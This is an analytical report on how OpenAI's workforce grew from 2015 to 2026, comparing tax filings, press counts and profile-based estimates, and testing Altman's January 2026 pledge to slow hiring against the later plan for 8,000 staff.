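# OpenAI's workforce before and after Sam Altman's January 2026 pledge to slow hiring

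## How OpenAI grew from 2015 to January 2026, and how its staff are counted

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others. Its stated aim is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at ..." (quoted by the Emerging Technology Observatory). In 2019 the nonprofit set up a commercial company to raise money for computing power and staff, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff now work on the commercial side.

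On 26 January 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would keep hiring but grow its staff much more slowly, because AI let fewer people do more. Judging this pledge requires knowing how fast the company was growing before it, which is difficult because OpenAI publishes no regular count of its employees. Outsiders' figures for the last quarter of 2025 range from 464 to 7,450.

### Terms

Headcount is the number of people a company employs on a given date. Net hiring is the change in headcount over a period, calculated as the number of people who joined minus the number who left. The growth rate is net hiring divided by headcount at the start of the period.

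A company's percentage growth rate can fall even when its net hiring holds steady or rises. A company of 1,000 that adds 2,000 people in a year grows by 200%. If it adds another 2,000 the next year, it grows by only 67%.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps, for instance by editing and running code. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which the company sells and its own staff use. A pull request is a proposed code change that a programmer or an agent submits for review before anyone merges it.

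### Where the numbers come from

Some headcount figures come from people inside OpenAI, such as an executive speaking at an event or an engineer writing a blog post. These figures are rounded and unaudited, but the people giving them have some firsthand knowledge of the company.

Other figures reach the press through employees, investors or documents. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI companies, builds its staff counts from company statements and such press reports. It aims to count full-time, permanent staff, excluding part-time data contractors, and warns users not to treat any single figure as completely reliable. In its work on revenue per employee, Epoch AI also notes that a staff count in a news report may date from months before the report.

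Another source is Form 990, the yearly tax return on which American nonprofits report how many people they employ. These are the most exact numbers available for OpenAI, but after 2018 they are the least useful. The nonprofit reported 52 people for 2016, according to Epoch AI, and 113 for 2018, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a page that reproduces the filing. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists 11.

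OpenAI had moved its researchers, rather than sacking them, to OpenAI LP, the new commercial company, which the nonprofit controlled but whose staff did not belong on the nonprofit's return. The nonprofit's spending on pay and benefits fell from $15.4 million in 2018 to $0.6 million in 2019. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page of figures from the returns, shows that the nonprofit paid Brockman and Sutskever $175,000 each in 2018 and $29,167 each in 2019. The second sum is two months' pay at the old rate, so the payroll probably moved around the start of March 2019. OpenAI's return for 2023 lists two employees at the nonprofit, and its return for 2024 lists one.

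No public filing covers the commercial company in the same way. Companies listed on an American stock exchange give a headcount in their annual reports, but OpenAI is not listed. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026.

The remaining numbers are estimates based on online career profiles, mostly from LinkedIn and similar sites. Data firms count the profiles that list a company as the current employer, without using data from the company itself, and sell the results to recruiters, investors and sales teams. These counts include some contractors who list the client as their employer, former staff who haven't updated their profiles, and people who falsely claim to work there, but they miss staff who have no profile. Data firms also have to decide which of several company names a profile belongs to, and this choice greatly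 affects the count for OpenAI.

### The counts from 2016 to late 2025

There are two numbers for 2016, and both may well be right. In Sequoia's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), a recorded conversation at the investment firm whose office was OpenAI's first, Altman remembered 14 people "or something" sitting in the room that year. The 52 on the tax return covers everyone to whom the nonprofit paid wages at any point in the calendar year, including people who joined in December and people who had left by then. (Epoch AI dates the 52 to 31 December 2016, which is more precision than the form supports.)

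The count closest to ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 comes from Jon Victor and Aaron Holmes of The Information, a technology news site, who wrote shortly after the launch that OpenAI had "just 375 full-time employees". Their article is undated, but it describes ChatGPT as running on GPT-3, which suggests it was published in the months before GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

The best count of OpenAI's staff dates from November 2023 and is the only one backed by a list of names. After the board dismissed Altman, nearly the whole staff signed an open letter in his support, and press reports put the company's total at about 770. Sherwood News later took the 702 names on the latest version of the letter it could find, or 91% of 770, and treated them as a snapshot of almost every employee.

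The most useful source for 2024 and 2025 is Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*). In his essay *Reflections on OpenAI*, published on 15 July 2025, he wrote that the company had a little over 1,000 people when he joined and over 3,000 a year later. The only figure between those dates comes from CIO&Leader's *OpenAI plans to scale upto 8,000 employees by 2026*, a trade press article that reports more than 1,500 people by late 2024. This is consistent with French-Owen's figures, but it is weak evidence because the article gives no source for it.

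In autumn 2025, Kalley Huang and two colleagues at The Information wrote that OpenAI had roughly 3,000 employees. The publication's chart of OpenAI's leadership, last updated in 2025 on 26 November, lists "more than 3,000".

| Date | Headcount | Kind of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, early days | about 14 | company statement, from memory in 2025 | Sequoia |
| 2016, whole year | 52 | filed accounts (everyone paid during the year) | Epoch AI |
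| 2018, whole year | 113 | filed accounts (everyone paid during the year) | Siviq |
| Winter 2022–23 | 375 | press report, full-time staff | The Information |
| November 2023 | about 770 | press reports, with 702 names on a letter | Sherwood News for the names |
| May 2024 | a little over 1,000 | former employee | French-Owen |
| Late 2024 | more than 1,500 | trade press, no source given | CIO&Leader |
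| Mid-2025 | over 3,000 | former employee | French-Owen |
| Autumn 2025 | roughly 3,000 | press report | The Information |
| 26 November 2025 | more than 3,000 | press report | The Information |

OpenAI almost certainly kept growing after the summer of 2025, although the last three rows, taken literally, show no growth. "More than 3,000" is a minimum, and probably an old one. By March 2026 the Financial Times was reporting about 4,500, according to Tetley (2026). Linear interpolation between 3,000 in mid-June 2025 and 4,500 in late March 2026 gives about 3,900 at the end of November and about 4,200 on the day Altman made his pledge. Both are better guesses for those dates than 3,000.

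### How fast it was growing

Growth rates are meaningful only between counts of the same kind. The two tax returns can be compared, and they show an increase from 52 to 113 in two years, or about 47% a year. The counts from insiders and the press from 2022 onwards can also be compared with each other, since all of them are meant to cover the company's own staff.

OpenAI grew from 375 employees in the winter of 2022–23 to about 770 in November 2023, an increase of 105% in roughly ten months. Over the next six months, to May 2024, it added roughly 230 people, an increase of 30%. Net hiring averaged about 40 people a month in both periods. From May 2024 to mid-2025, it rose to roughly 160 a month, adding about 2,000 people and increasing the workforce by about 200%.

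So the great wave of hiring did not follow directly on ChatGPT. It came a year and a half later.

If the March 2026 figure of 4,500 is right, net hiring stayed near 160 a month after mid-2025, but the growth rate fell to about 70% a year because the workforce was already much larger. The starting figure of "over 3,000" could be a few hundred too low, which would shift some of the hiring from the later period to the earlier one, but the 200% figure would still be wrong. In percentage terms, OpenAI's growth was already slowing before Altman said it would, and any test of the January pledge has to allow for that.

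French-Owen's figures also suggest that few people left. He wrote that after a year he was in the top 30% of staff by tenure. In a company of 3,000, that means at most 900 people had been there longer than he had. About 1,000 were there when he arrived, so at least 100 of them, roughly one in ten, had left, and some 2,100 people had joined since and stayed. This fits the low turnover that Sherwood News found in 2024 among the people who signed the letter. With so few departures, OpenAI's net hiring in these years nearly equalled its total hiring.

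### Why the data firms disagree

Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, estimated that OpenAI had 7,450 employees in the fourth quarter of 2025, well over twice The Information's figure of "more than 3,000" from the same quarter. A second Revelio Labs page gives 464 employees for December 2025.

One page lists the 7,450 people under "OpenAI Foundation", and the other lists the 464 under "OpenAI OpCo LLC". OpenAI Foundation is the current name of the original nonprofit, which reported one employee for 2024. Revelio Labs assigned it 4,725 for the end of that year. The firm's matching process has evidently attached most profiles that mention OpenAI to the nonprofit and the few others to one of the commercial entities. Revelio Labs also classes the Foundation as a financial services company and sorts its people into three departments of nearly equal size, the largest of which is "Finance and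 Operations".

Neither page's figure can be the headcount of the legal entity it names, and their sum, 7,914, is even further from any reported figure. The OpCo page also shows staff falling between 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI's actual headcount roughly doubled.

Revelio Labs' larger series might still be useful as an index of growth, if one ignores its level. It gives quarterly estimates from 2023 and the change from the year before, so one can compare it with the reported counts over three years.

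| Quarter | Reported headcount | Revelio Labs estimate | Estimate divided by reported count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 375 | 2,360 | 6.3 |
| Q4 2023 | about 770 | 3,124 | 4.1 |
| Q2 2024 | a little over 1,000 | 3,946 | just under 4 |
| Q4 2024 | more than 1,500 | 4,725 | about 3 |
| Q2 2025 | over 3,000 | 5,687 | just under 2 |
| Q4 2025 | more than 3,000 (about 3,900 by interpolation) | 7,450 | about 1.9 |

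The data firm's profile-based estimate also understates OpenAI's growth. Between the end of 2022 and mid-2025, it grows 2.4 times, while the reported headcount grows eightfold. The estimate is too high throughout, but by a factor that falls from six to two.

The gap between the estimated and reported headcounts is more regular than their ratio. In the first five rows, the estimate exceeds the reported count by 2,000 to 3,200 people. This would be expected if a slowly growing group of a few thousand people listed OpenAI as an employer on their profiles without being on its payroll. Who these people are is unknown, but Revelio Labs puts the median salary of the "employees" it finds at $13,000 in South Asia and $178,000 in North America. The lower figure looks more like contract work or hobbyists' profiles than OpenAI staff.

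Other data firms' estimates differ from Revelio Labs' and are sometimes inconsistent with each firm's own figures. Clay's *OpenAI* (2025) listed 4,323 employees on 21 April 2025, after a supposed 11% fall in a month, and 5,527 seven weeks later. That would be an increase of 1,204 in under two months, when OpenAI's net hiring was about 160 a month. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2025) gave a total of 2,659 in July, which is close to the actual number, but listed 5,012 employees in New York alone. Two days after the January pledge, Bitscale's *OpenAI* (2026) listed 2,138 employees and gave the founding year as 2011 instead of 2015. Any of these estimates that is close to a reported count is probably close by chance.

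News reports can mix the two kinds of number. In autumn 2025, The Information reported that former employees of Meta, the owner of Facebook, made up about 20% of OpenAI's staff. It had found about 630 of them among people who list OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn, then divided by a total of roughly 3,000 that clearly did not come from LinkedIn. If the real total was by then closer to 3,900, the share was about 16%.

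### The figure of 3,531

The most widely repeated number for OpenAI's staff is 3,531 employees in September 2024. It goes back at least to 2 December 2024, when Mortensen (2024) made it the headline figure of *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* without naming a source. He wrote the article for SEO.AI, a company that sells search-engine marketing software.

The article's breakdown still shows that the figure comes from LinkedIn. Mortensen divides the 3,531 people by job function, university and field of study, and the functions ("Community and Social Services", "Entrepreneurship", "Arts and Design") are LinkedIn's categories. OpenAI does not describe its staff that way. The breakdown also has the faults of profile data. The United States, India and the United Kingdom add up to 3,677 people and the job functions to 3,927, both more than the supposed worldwide total. Only 173 people are listed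 in research, fewer than the 230 in education.

The figure of 3,531 cannot be right as a headcount. OpenAI had a little over 1,000 people in May 2024 and over 3,000 in mid-2025, so it would have had to more than triple in four months and then shrink. The figure is unremarkable as a profile-based estimate, since Revelio Labs had 4,322 for the same quarter.

Much of the confusion over the 3,531 figure comes from the numbers published with it. Mortensen put it at the end of a yearly series in which the figures for 2022 and 2023, 375 and 770, are press counts. The change in measuring method therefore appears as growth of 358.6% in one year. Other sites copied the series. SQ Magazine prints it beside Unify's 2,659, an unsourced 6,400 and a total of 7,077 that it attributes to internal communications. The same page reports that bonuses for about 1,000 employees reached a third of the workforce,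 which implies a workforce of 3,000. Gomega, another marketing site, repeats the 3,531 after its own figures for earlier years, which include 52 employees in 2018. The nonprofit's return for 2018 gives 113, and 52 is the number for 2016.

Nobody should use 3,531 as OpenAI's headcount, for September 2024 or any other date, or compute a growth rate from it.

### What the new people were for

In its first years OpenAI hired researchers and engineers to support them. Altman told the Sequoia audience that in 2016 the idea of a company or a product was close to unimaginable, and that the group sat around whiteboards trying to decide what to do. They tried to build systems that could play video games and control a robot hand. The nonprofit's return for 2018, when it had 113 employees, lists both projects among its achievements.

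By the time of GPT-3, Altman said, OpenAI needed far more money to keep scaling its models and had to find a business that could pay for them. Its first product, in 2020, was an API, a service that lets other firms' software send requests to its models. Those firms built the applications and found the customers, so OpenAI needed few people of its own for that work. Altman recalled that hardly anyone outside Silicon Valley noticed the API, and that copywriting services were the only real businesses to come of it. But people enjoyed chatting with the model on the company's test page, which led to ChatGPT. OpenAI still had fewer than 400 full-time employees when it launched ChatGPT.

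OpenAI's workforce doubled in 2023 because a consumer product with a vast audience needs people a laboratory does not, such as engineers to keep it running, product managers, support staff and lawyers. By the spring of 2025, more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

The much larger wave of hiring from mid-2024 had several causes, but public counts do not show how many of the 2,000 new people were hired for each. OpenAI needed salespeople and engineers who work with customers to sell to businesses and governments. It also needed people for infrastructure, and Altman spoke in 2025 of the need to build enormous computing capacity. French-Owen described a very significant flow of engineers from Meta to OpenAI, and thought most of the infrastructure people he had seen come over from Meta and Instagram were quite strong. Fidji Simo, who had run Facebook, took over OpenAI's applications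 business in the summer of 2025, and The Information described a company turning to Meta's methods for raising revenue and gaining users.

Expanding abroad also required staff for legal, policy and local operations work as well as sales. SQ Magazine lists offices in London, Dublin and Singapore and vacancies in Tokyo, but its staff numbers for individual cities come from the same unreliable sources as its totals. The data firms' figures for departments are also unreliable. Mortensen's breakdown has 196 people in sales in 2024, while Bitscale's has 33 in January 2026, even though selling to companies was a central part of the business by then.

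Altman was wary of size well before the January pledge. At Sequoia, he said many companies grow because they think they are supposed to, then ship no more than before and have forty people in every meeting. He argued that if OpenAI grew, it should do a lot more things, with small teams that each had a great deal of responsibility. He did not yet argue that AI would reduce the number of people the work required.

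### Inside the company as it tripled

French-Owen had founded a company before he joined OpenAI, and he says he left without any quarrel. He worked on the product side, mostly on Codex towards the end. He calls his essay one person's view of a large organization, but it is the fullest first-hand description of the months in which the headcount grew from about 1,000 to about 3,000.

"Everything breaks when you scale that quickly," he wrote, citing how people communicate, who reports to whom, how products ship, how managers organise their teams and how the company hires. Nearly everyone in leadership was doing a very different job from the one they had two or three years before. He attributed about 70% of the much-discussed leadership departures to that alone. When he first asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, but there was by the time he left.

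OpenAI had no central committee for software architecture. The team that planned to do a piece of work usually decided how to do it, so teams duplicated each other's work. French-Owen found about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues, and three or four prototypes of Codex circulated before the company decided to launch one. The main server program had become a dumping ground for code, the automatic checks on new code failed more often than he expected, and the tests could take half an hour to run. He blamed the rapid growth of the engineering staff and a shortage of tools, and said that internal teams were putting a lot of effort into fixing the problems.

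French-Owen attributed both the duplicated work and the speed at OpenAI to people being able to start things without asking permission. Shortly before the launch of Codex, his team asked for experienced ChatGPT engineers and had two the next day, with no mention of quarterly planning or reallocating headcount. A small group had built the whole product in seven weeks, working most nights until eleven or midnight.

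French-Owen also noticed that employees' view of OpenAI depended on when they had joined. He wrote that it began as a group of scientists like those at Los Alamos, then more or less accidentally produced the most viral consumer app in history, and later aimed to sell to governments and large companies. The longest-serving employees still tended to see it as a research lab, but they were now a small minority. By mid-2025, around two-thirds of the staff had been there for about a year or less. The company was also filling many senior posts from outside, a change he mostly welcomed.

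In July 2025, six months before Altman pledged to slow hiring, French-Owen described how the team had designed Codex to be treated like a co-worker. A user could send it a task, leave it alone for a while, and get back a pull request. He called this a gamble because the models could then work for minutes at a time but not yet for hours.

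## What Altman said about hiring in January 2026

Altman made the January pledge during a live-streamed question-and-answer session for software developers, which began at 4 pm Pacific time on Monday 26 January 2026. The day before, he had announced it on X as "a town hall for AI builders" and asked for questions in the replies (post reproduced in ASCII.jp, 2026). OpenAI's forum page for the recording, *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*, describes the guests as builders "from across the AI ecosystem". According to Stellar Moments' summary of the hour-long recording, also titled *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), founders, students, a marketing consultant and a biosecurity researcher from Stanford asked him questions. Most of the audience were people who built, or might build, on OpenAI's models, rather than investors or staff.

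Altman discussed hiring for only a small part of the hour. Asked about job interviews, he described a planned change in how OpenAI tests engineers, then turned to how many people the company would need. He said OpenAI was "planning to dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" because "we'll be able to do so much more with fewer people". The quotations come from Tarre (2026), *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers*, a trade press report published the next day.

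He then said he did not want to "hire super aggressively", then discover that AI could do much of the work and have "some sort of very uncomfortable conversation". He hoped other companies would avoid this mistake too. He concluded that "the right approach for us will be to hire more slowly but keep hiring". Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace* takes this part of the answer from Business Insider's report.

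### What he left open

Altman gave no headcount target or start or end date for the slowdown, and he didn't list the teams it would affect. He also didn't say whether "slow" meant fewer hires or only a lower growth rate. Tangermann wrote that hiring would slow, while Tarre wrote that headcount would grow more slowly.

The difference is large for a company growing as fast as OpenAI. The figures below show how many employees it would have had at three different hiring paces, starting from the estimated 4,200 it had on the day of the pledge.

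| Pace after the pledge | Net hiring per month | Headcount in January 2027 | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate unchanged | 245 | about 7,100 | 70% |
| Net hiring unchanged | 160 | about 6,100 | 46% |
| Net hiring halved | 80 | about 5,200 | 23% |

If Altman meant the growth rate, OpenAI could have kept its promise while adding somewhat more people each month than before. "Hire more slowly" fits that reading less well, and most listeners probably understood him to mean fewer new people each month. By that reading, net hiring should have fallen well below 160 a month. But he didn't commit to that, and "planning to" describes an intention that a company can revise.

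### The argument, step by step

Altman argued for hiring slowly because he expected AI to greatly raise each employee's output. In his view, a company that hires fast before that happens may end up with too many people, and dismissing them would be worse than never having hired them.

He supported the premise with examples of software work. According to Stellar Moments, he predicted that by the end of 2026, a good idea and $100 to $1,000 of computing would produce software that had once taken a team a year. He also said that OpenAI's staff had each built their own ways of working with Codex. He offered no measurement of how much more they were getting done, and much of OpenAI's recent hiring was for work other than writing code.

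AI seemed to have had little effect on employment at other companies so far. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study published in February 2026 that surveyed thousands of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 90% reported that AI had had no effect on employment over the previous three years. This is weak evidence against Altman, though, because OpenAI gets its own tools before anyone else and has unusually many employees who know how to use them. The survey also can't refute his forecast, since it covered only past years.

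It is less certain that higher output per person would leave OpenAI with too many people. The number of people a company needs is its total work divided by the work each person can do. If output per person doubles while the work triples, the company needs 50% more people. OpenAI's work was growing very fast. Zitron reported from the company's audited accounts, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, that revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. Revenue is a poor measure of work, but a company whose sales multiply by three and a half in a year needs a very large gain in productivity before it has more people than it needs.

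Even then, the company might not have to dismiss anyone. At the 2024–25 turnover rate of roughly one in ten, a company of 4,200 would lose about 420 people a year and could shrink by that many by not replacing them. Removing a larger surplus would require dismissals or years of waiting, so low turnover makes overhiring harder to undo. This supports Altman's argument only if the surplus is large.

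Layoffs are clearly worse than slow hiring for people who already have jobs. Rogelberg mentions that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, announced in April 2026 that it would lay off about 1,000 people, or 16% of its staff, and cited AI as a reason. That is roughly the conversation Altman hoped to avoid. But slow hiring spares existing staff partly at the expense of people trying to get in, and OpenAI doesn't have to tell the people it would otherwise have hired. Rogelberg also cites a 2025 study by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment of most experienced workers held steady or grew.

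The conclusion also depends on when the gains arrive. A company that holds back on hiring loses little if they arrive in six months, but if they take three years, it will be short of people all that time, in OpenAI's case while competing with Google and Anthropic. Altman had earlier been vaguer about the timing. In a March 2025 passage saved by the blogger jsr6720 in *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview*, he told Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, that each software engineer would "do much, much more for a while", but that "at some point", "maybe we do need less software engineers". Ten months later he was prepared to plan OpenAI's staffing around the idea, though he hedged by continuing to hire.

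The argument reasonably supports cautious hiring at a company that is unsure how fast AI will improve, because hiring people later is easier than laying them off. It doesn't establish how much OpenAI should slow hiring, and it would justify a "dramatic" slowdown only if the gains were both large and soon to arrive.

### More engineers in the world, slower growth at OpenAI

The first question of the session was about the Jevons paradox, the observation, originally about coal, that people may use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently, because the lower cost creates new demand. The questioner asked whether cheaper code would mean fewer software engineers or more.

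Altman expected more people to do software engineering, but he also expected the work to change. Engineers would spend much less time typing and debugging code and more time directing AI systems. According to Tarre, he argued that this would increase demand for people who can tell computers what to do. He also expected many people to use software written for one person or a small group. If that counted as software engineering, he thought the field would account for a larger share of the world economy.

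This is compatible with the January pledge, because OpenAI could grow slowly, or even shrink, while the total number of engineers rose. Suppose AI triples what an engineer can produce. If demand for software then quadruples, the world needs a third more engineers, but a company whose work only doubles needs a third fewer. Much of the new demand Altman described would arise outside software companies, among people making tools for themselves, whom he counted as engineers.

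In another answer, Altman told the audience that building a product had become easy and that the hard part was getting anyone to pay attention to it. This helps to explain why a company's staff might grow more slowly than its output, because the company gains less from hiring another engineer than it used to. By the same reasoning, however, it would hire more people to find customers, and Altman didn't exempt sales staff from the slowdown.

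Altman had earlier wanted OpenAI to do a lot more things as it grew, so it is a strange example of a company whose work grows slowly. His claims that AI lets fewer people do more and that cheaper software creates more work are hard to test together on one company, because slow hiring would fit the first and fast hiring would fit the second.

### Whether money was the reason

Tangermann, writing for the news site Futurism in the week of the town hall, connected the slowdown to OpenAI's finances. In December 2025 Altman had sent staff a "code red" memo urging them to focus on improving ChatGPT, as competitors were catching up and financial pressure was growing. In January the company announced ads in ChatGPT, which Altman had called a "last resort" in 2024. OpenAI planned to spend well over $1 trillion on data centres in the coming years, and experts had warned that it could run out of cash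 within 18 months.

The memo is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Tangermann describes it, it told employees what to work on and did not mention hiring. A company racing to improve its main product might well want more engineers. TechCentral.ie, however, reports that Altman's instruction to prioritise the chatbot and business tools was meant to control costs, and that it led OpenAI to put expensive side projects such as the video generator Sora on hold.

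OpenAI's costs rose from $12.48 billion in 2024 to $34 billion in 2025, and its operating loss rose from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion, according to audited accounts that Zitron obtained in June 2026 and the Financial Times verified. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was wary of leaked numbers but thought investors learned little new from them about the direction of the company's finances. Altman would have known the rough figures in January.

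The net loss attributable to OpenAI is the most alarming figure in the accounts but the least relevant to hiring. It rose from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion in 2025, the nearly eightfold increase in Zitron's headline. The 2025 figure includes a $41.55 billion loss from revaluing investors' convertible interests and warrants, which required no payment by OpenAI. Other adjustments, some in the opposite direction, bring the total down to $38.53 billion. The operating loss, which excludes the revaluation, rose about 2.4 times.

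TechCentral.ie puts the loss at $8 billion, excluding share awards and accounting charges. Excluding only share awards leaves an operating loss of about $15 billion, so the $8 billion figure must also leave out other non-cash costs, probably computing that OpenAI obtained with Microsoft credits. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg had earlier reported in *OpenAI's First Half Results* that the company burned $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025. If it used close to $8 billion in cash over the whole year, it burned more than twice as much in the second half as in the first. This supports Tangermann's account of a company under growing pressure by January.

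However, OpenAI ended 2025 with just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it cash, according to Zitron. In March 2026 it raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, TechSpot reported. Altman could not have been sure of that sum in January, but few companies in real danger of running out of cash can raise that much two months later. If a lack of cash had been the main reason for hiring slowly, the new money would have removed it, and the report of the 8,000 plan came in the same month.

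### What an employee costs

How much slower hiring would have saved depends on what each new employee costs. OpenAI doesn't publish that figure for the whole company, but its British subsidiary files accounts. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that the subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them.

| UK staff costs, 2025 | Total | Per employee |
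|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | £87.3 million | £794,000 |
| Share awards | £168 million | £1.53 million |
| Pensions and other benefits (the remainder) | £2.7 million | £25,000 |
| Total | £258 million | £2.35 million |

Almost two-thirds of the cost is share awards, which pay employees in stock instead of money. The company records the estimated value of the shares as a cost, usually spread over the period in which the employee earns them, but pays no cash. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because each then owns a slightly smaller part of the company. The cash cost of a British employee was therefore about £820,000.

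These are averages for a small and expensive office, so a few very large packages could raise them far above what a typical employee receives. Endole, a company-data site, lists 55 employees for 2024, and Ingham gives staff costs of £60.7 million for that year, or £1.1 million per employee. In 2025 the number of employees doubled and the average cost per employee more than doubled, probably in large part because of share awards.

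The subsidiary's turnover also rose, from £79.2 million to £293 million. The subsidiary charges its American parent for research and development, so its turnover partly reflects the group's spending in Britain rather than sales to customers there. The rise is therefore not evidence that each employee was producing far more.

Figures for the whole company suggest that the British awards were not unusual. OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* gives the total as 46.2% of revenue, or about $6 billion. But 4,000 is close to the year-end headcount, while the British accounts use the average headcount over the year. Dividing $6 billion by an average headcount of about 3,000 gives $2 million per employee,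 about the same as the British figure of £1.53 million at 2025 exchange rates.

So the British figures can be used for a rough estimate. If OpenAI had halved its net hiring to 80 people a month throughout 2026, it would have employed an average of 480 fewer people over the year than at the old pace. At the British cash cost of about $1.1 million per person, that would have saved around $0.5 billion, or 1.5% of what the company spent in 2025. Counting share awards, the saving would have been about $1.5 billion, or just over 4%. OpenAI's bill from Microsoft in 2025 was $17.2 billion, half of its total costs.

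The true saving might be larger, because researchers also use expensive computing power, but OpenAI's losses came mainly from computing, and slower hiring could do little to reduce them. Money may still have been part of the reason. Half a billion dollars is worth saving, and existing shareholders gain when a company hands out less stock. Fortune also reported in February that OpenAI was planning to list its shares later in the year, which would have given it a motive to look careful with costs. But money is more plausible as an additional reason than as a replacement for the one Altman gave.

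In April 2026, less than three months after the pledge, OpenAI leased a London office with room for 544 people as part of plans to more than double its local workforce of about 200.

### Altman on companies that blame AI

In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, Altman told CNBC-TV18 that some companies were "AI washing", or "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". He said he didn't know what share of layoffs this accounted for, and that AI really was displacing some workers too. He expected that effect to become noticeable over the next few years, along with new kinds of jobs.

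Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, an economic research centre, told Rogelberg that companies were using AI as an excuse for shrinking margins and revenue that had other causes, such as cautious consumers. Her centre had found no significant change between the launch of ChatGPT and March 2026 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stayed unemployed.

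Altman was announcing slower hiring in January, not layoffs, so the charge doesn't apply to him directly. But his explanation raises the same question, because he too attributed a staffing decision to AI when his company had financial reasons to make it. Unlike most companies, OpenAI also had a commercial interest in that explanation, since it sells tools that are supposed to let fewer people do more, and Altman was speaking to potential customers. David Stout, founder of the AI company WebAI, has argued that pressure to justify enormous investments leads technology founders to predict mass displacement of workers.

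At the town hall, Altman also warned that companies slow to adopt AI would eventually be "outcompeted by a fully AI company", which Stellar Moments describes as a rack of processors with no people. He acknowledged that this was self-serving coming from the head of OpenAI, but said he believed it.

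## The plan for 8,000 employees and OpenAI's headcount during 2026

On 21 March 2026, eight weeks after the January pledge, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. It cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Most of the new staff would work in product development, engineering, research and sales. Tetley (2026) summarised the story for Bloomberg the same day in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, and noted that OpenAI had not immediately responded to a request for comment.

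The stated reason was competition. According to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, Google was gaining everyday chatbot users and Anthropic was gaining business customers. The claim about Anthropic was based on card and billing data from more than 50,000 customers of Ramp, a payments company, which suggested that most firms buying AI for the first time now chose Anthropic. An OpenAI spokesperson called it "insane" to infer market share from such data, and compared this to working out global lemon sales from a child's lemonade stand. Business Chief quotes no objection to the figure of 8,000. This is only mild support for the figure, but a press office that objected so strongly to the market-share claim would probably have disputed a badly wrong headcount too.

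Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) also linked the plan to OpenAI's push to sell to businesses, and contrasted it with layoffs and hiring pauses at many American companies, which often cited AI. These articles all repeat the Financial Times, so the evidence for the 8,000 plan is one report based on two anonymous sources.

The office leases are better corroboration because they come from the property market. Five days before the Financial Times story, The Real Deal's *OpenAI surges past 1M sf of offices in SF* (2026) reported that OpenAI had subleased about 280,000 square feet at Dropbox's former headquarters, which brought its San Francisco offices to more than a million square feet. On 24 March, The Real Deal reported a further expansion, to a campus in Mountain View. Offices commonly allow 150 to 200 square feet per person. At that density, the Dropbox space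 would hold 1,400 to 1,900 people, and the San Francisco offices together would hold 5,000 to 6,700, more than OpenAI then employed worldwide.

The leases show that OpenAI was preparing to get much bigger, but they don't confirm a target for December 2026, because companies lease space years ahead. OpenAI had reportedly been looking at the Dropbox space since earlier in the year, which puts the search close to the date of the pledge.

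### Twelve people a day

Adding a net 3,500 people in the 285 days from 21 March to the end of the year means about 12 a day, the figure Business Chief credits to the Financial Times, or 17 each weekday. If one employee in ten still left each year, OpenAI would also have to replace nearly 500 people, bringing the total to about 4,000 hires, or 14 a day.

The planned growth is 78% in a little over nine months. At the same rate for a full year, it would be about 110%.

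| Period | Net hiring | Per month | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to mid-2025 | about 2,000 | 160 | about 200% |
| Mid-2025 to March 2026 | about 1,500 | 160 | 70% |
| March to December 2026, as planned | about 3,500 | 370 | 110% |

Over the whole of 2026, the plan implied about 3,900 more people, twice as many as OpenAI added in 2025.

The plan for 8,000 employees would have more than doubled net hiring compared with the year to mid-2025. It would still have been a slowdown in percentage terms, because the yearly growth rate would have fallen from 200% to 110%.

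This defence fails because, as the middle row shows, growth had already fallen to about 70% a year by the time Altman made his pledge. The plan would therefore have raised both the growth rate and the number of people added. At January's growth rate, OpenAI would have had about 7,100 employees a year later. The plan was to have 900 more than that at an earlier date.

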